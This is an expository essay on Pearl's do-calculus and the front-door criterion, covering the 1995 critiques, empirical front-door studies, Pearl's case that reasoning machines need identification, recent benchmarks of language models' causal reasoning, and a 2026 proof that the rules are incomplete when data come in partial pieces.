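Rosenbaum's other example was of the same kind. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared cancer patients who received vitamin C with those who did not, and concluded that the vitamin lengthened survival. A randomised trial in 1985 found no evidence for this. Pearl pointed out that the diagram for the earlier study needs a confounding arc. But Cameron and Pauling believed that their two groups were close to random samples, so they would have left the arc out, and they could not have discovered the mistake by using Pearl's method.

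Rosenbaum wanted researchers to justify their assumptions, for instance by assigning treatments at random or showing that a conclusion survives large violations. He also favoured simple theories with many predictions that data could contradict, which he considered the opposite of seeking conditions that barely identify an effect. Pearl answered that scientists cannot retest every assumption in every study. The result of the vitamin C trial, for example, should enter later diagrams as a missing arrow. This is a good argument for a notation that can record such results, but it only helps with arrows that someone has already tested. Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, repeated a comment by the statistician Dennis Lindley that Pearl's conditions may be difficult to check, and saw no sign that Pearl would disagree.

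### Smoking, tar and the missing arc

Imbens and Rubin objected that diagrams make assumptions easy to overlook, and wrote that Pearl's methods "can easily lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence". They called it misleading to present the smoking example, as Pearl had, as if the main assumption were that smoking causes cancer only through tar. Smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where they take in tar from polluted air, or to spend time with other smokers. A researcher who used the front-door formula would then wrongly attribute the whole difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers to smoking.

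Pearl apologised for his "terse summary" but defended the diagram. He replied that it showed the assumption by omitting a confounding arc between smoking and tar, as the second condition of the front-door criterion requires. He argued that researchers should ask, for every unlinked pair of variables, whether an arrow or arc belongs there. He has the better of the argument on the charge of concealment, since city air is the kind of answer a researcher would be looking for when asking this question.

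Cox and Wermuth noticed the assumption but thought that situations where anyone could make it with confidence were "likely to be exceptional". Pearl's rejoinder does not address this. Freedman later raised the same doubt about the tar example, and added that smoking might cause cancer by other routes and that nobody can accurately measure tar in living people. Imbens suggested another hidden cause, a hazardous workplace that both deposits tar and causes cancer. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie did not dispute Freedman's criticism and deferred to cancer specialists. The example therefore illustrates the algebra but does not show that such diagrams are common.

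### Birds, age and sex

Glenn Shafer, who was developing a theory of causality based on probability trees, doubted that anyone could change one equation and leave the others alone, even in the fumigant study. He argued that anyone who tried to control the birds couldn't fix their number exactly and might affect the crop in other ways. Cox and Wermuth asked whether setting a patient's diastolic blood pressure means setting the systolic pressure too. Robins objected that Pearl's model treats even age and sex as variables that somebody could set. Freedman noted that some people would ask how much Harriet would have earned as a man, while others think that setting a person's sex makes no sense even in a thought experiment.

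Pearl replied that do(x) is a hypothetical action. For example, we can work out how the tides would change if the moon slowed down, although nobody can slow it. If a practical intervention has side effects, the researcher should model it as several actions at once. Age and sex have no causes within the diagram, so there is no equation to delete, and P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x). In a discrimination case, the relevant cause is the employer's awareness of the plaintiff's sex, which can be changed.

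The last point is convincing, and Imbens cites an experiment that did something similar for race by changing white-sounding names to African-American-sounding ones. Obesity is more difficult because diet, exercise and surgery can all reduce it, and they may affect mortality differently. Pearl has since maintained that do(obesity = x) is still well defined, as a "virtual intervention" independent of diet or exercise. Imbens doubts that anyone should care about an effect that is not tied to an intervention we can imagine. Pearl's 1995 advice to model the side effects of the real intervention seems more useful here.

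None of this undermines the three rules. Robins described a weaker model in which only the treatments of interest must be things one can set, and it gives the same formula for their effects. He stated that his criticism did not affect the graphical rules.

### Counterfactuals and ignorability

Rubin and his followers define causal effects in terms of potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y(x) is the value that Y would take for a particular person if X were x. Each person receives only one treatment, so the other values are counterfactual. Michael Sobel, a sociologist, questioned Pearl's claim that the back-door criterion is equivalent to ignorability, which is a condition on potential outcomes. He pointed out that the claim assumes Y(x) has the distribution P(y|do(x)), and that without this assumption neither condition implies the other.

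Pearl agreed and supplied the missing link by defining Y(x) as the solution for Y once X = x replaces the equation for X. Missing arrows and arcs then translate into statements about potential outcomes. For the smoking diagram, they include these two:

- Y(z,x) = Y(z): once tar is fixed, smoking makes no difference to cancer.
- Z(x) is independent of X and Y(z): the tar that a person would have at a given level of smoking is unrelated to whether the person smokes and to the person's susceptibility to cancer.

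Robins started from his own counterfactual models and proved a matching result, that Pearl's equations are equivalent to one of those models. Together, these results answer Sobel's objection, at least for anyone who accepts the structural equations.

Dawid thought that counterfactuals were unnecessary for predicting the effects of actions, because one can add a variable to the diagram for the decision to intervene and then use ordinary conditional probabilities. Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes noted that the three rules can also be derived this way. Dawid considered counterfactuals essential for asking what caused a known outcome, such as whether a father's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia, but he thought that data seldom determine the answer. Pearl accepted that Dawid's formulation had advantages, but kept his own equations partly because they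 also help with such questions.

Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes had a practical reason to prefer diagrams to ignorability, since even experts misjudge conditional independence. They had heard many statistically trained people deny that two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. On a diagram, one can see that the common effect is a collider, with arrows pointing into it from both causes.

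Some useful knowledge cannot be expressed in a diagram, however. Imbens and Rubin's example was a trial in which patients do not always follow their assignment. Suppose that, of those assigned to a treatment, 60 per cent take it and 50 per cent recover, while of the others, 20 per cent take it and 42 per cent recover. Suppose also that assignment affects recovery only through the treatment, and that nobody would take the treatment only if not assigned to it, an assumption called monotonicity. Patients who would take the treatment either way, or refuse it either way, then recover equally often in both groups. The difference of 8 percentage points in recovery must come from the 40 per cent who would follow either assignment, so the average effect on them is 0.08/0.40 = 0.20.

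Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, answered that a structural model can include monotonicity in the same notation. That is true, but the researcher has to state monotonicity separately from the diagram, and the rules of do-calculus do not use it.

### The request for applications

Imbens and Rubin ended their commentary by saying they would remain somewhat sceptical until they saw convincing applications to substantive questions. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2014), Pearl traced an "arrow-phobic culture" among economists to this commentary. Imbens still knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the front-door criterion. He complained that books on causal diagrams relied on toy models, while rival methods had come with detailed empirical examples. In his view, the hard part of causal research is finding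 a believable diagram, which is much harder than establishing identifiability. Economists also rarely use the large, complicated models for which do-calculus would help most.

Pearl found "much truth" in the complaint about examples. He blamed economists for rejecting graphs and contrasted them with epidemiologists, for whom diagrams had become a second language. That rejection may explain why economists had produced so few applications, but Pearl's reply named no applications from any field.

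Several front-door studies have now appeared. One of the newest, *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, reanalyses a trial that randomly assigned 640 infants to eat or avoid peanuts. Some families did not comply, for generally unknown reasons, so the back-door criterion does not identify the effect of actually eating peanuts. The analysis uses three types of peanut-specific antibody, measured at 12, 30 and 60 months, as the variables that carry the effect. It estimates that high consumption throughout the trial, compared with low consumption, reduced the rate of peanut allergy at 60 months by 7.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 10.2).

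The paper cautions that the antibodies may not capture the whole immune response, and that peanut in the home may affect both the antibodies and the allergy, much as a hazardous workplace affects both tar and cancer in Imbens's example. It also cites a 2022 result by Rohit Bhattacharya and Razieh Nabi that the front-door assumptions can be tested with data under mild conditions, which somewhat weakens the first of Pearl's two limits.

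Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, studied 95.6 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers tipped on 20.4 per cent of ordinary rides but on only 8.7 per cent of rides where they had agreed to share the car for a lower fare. Passengers who agree to share still ride alone if the company's algorithm finds no match, so the study uses whether they actually shared as the variable between agreeing and tipping.

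The summary figures are enough for a rough front-door calculation. Among rides where the passenger agreed to share, the tipping rate was 8.6 per cent with a match and 9.2 per cent without one. About 70 per cent found a match, so sharing explains 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.4 percentage points, of the 11.7-point gap. The full analysis by Bellemare and colleagues, which adjusts for fare, route and time, also attributes almost all of the gap to the kind of passenger who agrees to share. The lower fare is a possible weak point, since it could affect tips even when nobody else gets in. Bellemare and colleagues argue that the fare influences the choice to share rather than resulting from it, and report that their overall conclusion also holds without adjusting for the fare.

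In an earlier study, from 2018, Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin estimated the effect of signing up for job training on earnings, using actual enrolment as the variable between the two. According to Bellemare and colleagues, the front-door estimates came close to the experimental estimates but did not match them exactly. Glynn and Kashin wrote that the front-door assumptions do not hold for job training programmes.

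## Why Pearl says a reasoning machine needs identification

The 1995 discussion concerned researchers who draw a diagram and work out whether their data can answer a question, and Pearl later argued that a machine would have to do the same. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he wrote that almost all learning machines of the time tuned their parameters to a stream of inputs without a model of what produced those inputs. They could not answer questions about actions they had never encountered, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?", and he concluded that human-level AI could not emerge from such machines alone. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he called an understanding of cause and effect necessary, though not sufficient, for human-level intelligence.

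### The inference engine

Both articles describe an "inference engine" with three inputs: assumptions in the form of a causal diagram, a query such as P(y|do(x)), and data. The engine first derives an estimand. It then applies the estimand to the data to get an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Finally, it reports how well the data fit the diagram.

In Pearl's example, the query is the effect of a drug on recovery, and the diagram has gender affecting both drug use and recovery. The estimand is the back-door formula, which uses the recovery rates of men and women. Any sound statistical method can estimate these rates, and Pearl considers deep learning very good at this step. The test of fit can't reject this diagram. The diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence that the data could contradict, and the answer depends entirely on the assumptions.

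Suppose nobody recorded gender. The drug and recovery then form a bow, so the engine reports that the query is non-identifiable and stops. It can do this before reading any patient records, because it needs only the diagram and a list of the measured variables. Pearl puts this check first because a program without it would still produce a number. With the invented figures for illness severity given earlier, that number would make a helpful drug look harmful.

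The engine can also apply a result to a new setting. In that example, half the patients were severe cases, and the drug raised the recovery rate from 0.45 to 0.65. If another hospital has 80 per cent severe cases, and the drug works as before within each group, the same formula with the new shares gives recovery rates of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 with the drug and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30 without it. The diagram shows which part of the formula to replace. Pearl argues that machines trained in one environment fail in another partly because associations alone do not contain this information.

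Some critics accept Pearl's separation of identification from estimation but not the rest of his approach. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, strongly agrees that qualitative causal models and quantitative statistics serve different purposes, but doubts that the do operator makes sense as a general construct.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

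Pearl bases his claim about the limits of learning machines on a division of questions into three levels, which *The Book of Why* calls the ladder of causation:

- Seeing covers questions about P(y|x). A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- Doing covers questions about P(y|do(x)), such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its price. Past sales at a high price may mislead, because the shop may have raised the price when conditions were different.
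- Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given that he left after two years. Even an experiment cannot answer this, because nobody can rerun Joe's life.

According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a precise version of this claim, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. If someone draws a system of structural equations at random from any smooth distribution over such systems, then with probability 1, knowing every answer at one level leaves some question at the next level open. This is because another system gives all the same answers at the lower level but a different answer to that question.

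The theorem therefore holds only "almost always". For example, if X is a coin toss and Y copies X, experiments can answer every counterfactual question about them. But the exceptions concern only the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, for every system, observation alone cannot answer every question about interventions.

One of their examples describes two systems that give the same results in every experiment but differ in what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. One coin determines who gets the treatment, and a second coin determines who survives. In the first system, patients survive on heads, treated or not. In the second, treated patients survive on heads and untreated patients on tails. In both systems, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive, so no trial can distinguish them. Yet a treated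 patient who died would have died anyway in the first system, but would have survived without it in the second.

Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, but lower-level data need a supplement, such as a causal diagram. Do-calculus uses the diagram to answer questions about actions. Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, generalise do-calculus to counterfactuals, the third level, with three rules that they prove complete for identifying counterfactuals from observational and experimental distributions.

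### Diagrams, experiments and text

The engine receives its diagram as an input, so the 1995 question of who justifies the diagram applies to machines too. Pearl acknowledges that every conclusion depends on the assumed structure, and that a wrong diagram that fits the data equally well can lead to substantial errors. His seven tools also include causal discovery, in which programs search for diagrams whose implied independences match the data. This sometimes narrows the candidates enough to answer a query.

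Observational data often cannot determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, X ← Z ← Y. If the starting variable (X in the first chain, Y in the second) is a fair coin, and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10 per cent error rate, both chains generate the same observational distribution. But after do(X=1), the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second. A program that relies on independences alone cannot distinguish the two chains.

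A machine that can act can also learn the effects of its actions by trying them. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of actions through play, and that AI planners learn them by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at the level of doing. A machine that can safely try an action many times does not need to identify the action's effect from observations. Pearl adds that the limits do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals matter less. His argument is strongest for actions that nobody can or should try first, such as banning cigarettes, and for counterfactuals, which trial and error cannot settle.

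Pearl's argument is harder to apply to language models. The hierarchy theorem limits what follows from the observed values of a set of variables. But a sentence such as "smoking causes cancer" reports what a person concluded from experiments or from a causal model, so it already contains information about the effects of actions. The theorem therefore does not confine a system that learns from such sentences to the first level, or limit how much causal knowledge it can acquire. Such a system may even have learned the rules of do-calculus from the published papers. Pearl's two articles were about systems that learn from statistical data, so extending his conclusion to language models requires a further argument.

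But if no text contains the answer to a new question, a language model has to work out, as the engine does, whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer it. Testing is needed to find out whether a model can do this.

### Tests of language models

The best-known test, CLadder, dates from 2023. Each question describes a causal diagram, gives some probabilities and has a yes-or-no answer. Early models scored slightly above chance, and current reasoning models regularly exceed 90 per cent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. For many questions about an average effect, a model can almost always get the right answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached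 87 per cent using only superficial features of the questions.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the diagram, the background conditions or both from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the questions no longer contained the information that formal causal reasoning requires. A model that uses shortcuts on CLadder might still be able to reason properly, but models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test of similar design.

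*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests identification more directly. It generates a random causal diagram, a story that describes it and a table of data. The model is an agent that can write and run code. If the requested effect is not identifiable, the model should abstain, even though the table always contains figures that a careless analyst could use. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. Irrigation and erosion form a bow, so the effect of irrigation on erosion is not identifiable.

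About a third of the 100 tasks in the main exam have right or wrong answers, including those where the model should abstain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 per cent of these, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4 per cent, GPT-5.5 81.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.7 per cent. The figures combine abstention with other tasks of this kind, so they do not measure identification alone. Leban and colleagues use newly generated stories, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores. The result suggests that the best language models can do much of what the engine does when a story supplies the diagram.

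Real research questions do not come with a causal diagram. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions on 139 real datasets from published papers and textbooks, and scores identification separately from estimation. A leading model chose the right general strategy in 81 per cent of cases, but got every detail of the identification right in only 38 per cent. These results date from February 2026, before GPT-6, so newer models may do better. The gap between the two scores fits Imbens's complaint that the hard part of causal research is finding believable assumptions.

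A plausible answer can also hide a failure of identification. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests complete analyses from research question to code, reports that a model can get the direction of an effect right even though its code estimates the wrong quantity.

Do-calculus can help catch such errors. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) presents a program that searches for a derivation connecting a language model's formula to the correct estimand. Two valid formulas can look different, so benchmarks that compare them as text mark some correct answers wrong. Feedback from the program also helped models correct their mistakes. The program uses do-calculus to check a formula that the language model proposes, whereas Pearl's engine derives the formula itself.

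### When the data come in pieces

Pearl wrote that do-calculus predicts the effect of a policy "whenever feasible" and otherwise exits with failure. The 2006 proofs support this when one dataset records all the observed variables. Later proofs cover several experiments, if each one either measures or sets every variable. Many real datasets leave some variables out. For example, one survey might cover diet and weight, and another weight and income.

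Summaries of the theory often leave out these conditions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, states that "any identifiable causal query is identifiable via these rules". In November 2026, Kivva and colleagues proved this false if the data may be any collection of observational or experimental distributions, each covering only some of the variables.

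Their counterexample is the diagram W ← X ← U → Z → T, where U is hidden. Suppose X and Z are the schooling of two siblings, W and T are their respective incomes, and U is their family background. Three surveys each record one pair of variables: X with Z, X with T, and Z with W. The goal is to find P(w,t), the probability of each pair of sibling incomes.

By d-separation, W and T are independent given X, so

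P(w,t) = Σx P(w|x) P(x,t).

The second survey supplies P(x,t), but no survey records W and X together, so P(w|x) is missing. The third survey restricts it, because for every z

P(z,w) = Σx P(w|x) P(x,z).

These are linear equations in the unknown values P(w|x), and they may have many solutions. It does not matter which one we choose. Since P(x,t) = Σz P(t|z) P(x,z), the first formula becomes

P(w,t) = Σz P(t|z) Σx P(w|x) P(x,z),

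and the inner sum equals P(z,w) for every solution. The three surveys therefore fix P(w,t), even when they do not fix P(w|x).

To show that the rules cannot derive this answer, Kivva and colleagues let each observed variable be 1 or −1, which here can stand for high and low. They construct a family of models in which

P(x,z) = (1 + c·xz)/4,

P(x,t) = (1 + cb·xt)/4,

P(z,w) = (1 + ca·zw)/4,

P(w,t) = (1 + cab·wt)/4.

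Here c is the correlation between the siblings' schooling, a is the correlation between the first sibling's schooling and income, and b is the same for the second sibling. The surveys give c, cb and ca. If c = 0.2 and a = b = 0.5, both siblings have high schooling with probability 1.2/4 = 0.3, and cb and ca are both 0.1. Multiplying cb by ca and dividing by c gives cab = 0.1 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.05, so both siblings have high incomes with probability 1.05/4 = 0.2625.

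If c = 0, the siblings' schooling is unrelated, and every combination has probability 0.25 in each survey, whatever a and b are. The answer is still fixed at P(w,t) = 0.25, because nothing connects the siblings' incomes, but the formula now requires dividing 0 × 0 by 0.

Kivva and colleagues prove that any ratio of polynomials that gives the right answer when c is not zero must have a denominator that is zero when c = 0. This means the answer can't be derived with the rules and standard probability steps, because such a derivation would yield a single formula made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and that formula would have to work for every positive distribution that fits the diagram, including those with c = 0.

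A computer can still find the answer easily. In the binary case, it can check whether X and Z are independent in the first survey. If they are, P(w,t) = P(w)P(t), and if not, the linear equations have a single solution. This procedure uses the data to choose between two formulas, whereas do-calculus derives one formula from the diagram alone.

The 2006 theorems remain correct, but when the sources are partial, an engine that uses only the rules may report failure even though the data determine the answer. Kivva and colleagues do not offer a complete method for such problems, and they expect that one will need tools beyond rule-based derivations.

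Their example involves no action, since both the question and the surveys belong to the level of seeing and the diagram supplies only independences. But we can easily add an action by replacing the three surveys with three trials of a school grant that affects only schooling, each measuring one of the same pairs of variables. The trials determine P(w,t|do(grant)) by the same argument. The grant might have no effect, and the trials would then produce the same numbers as the surveys, so again no single formula can work.
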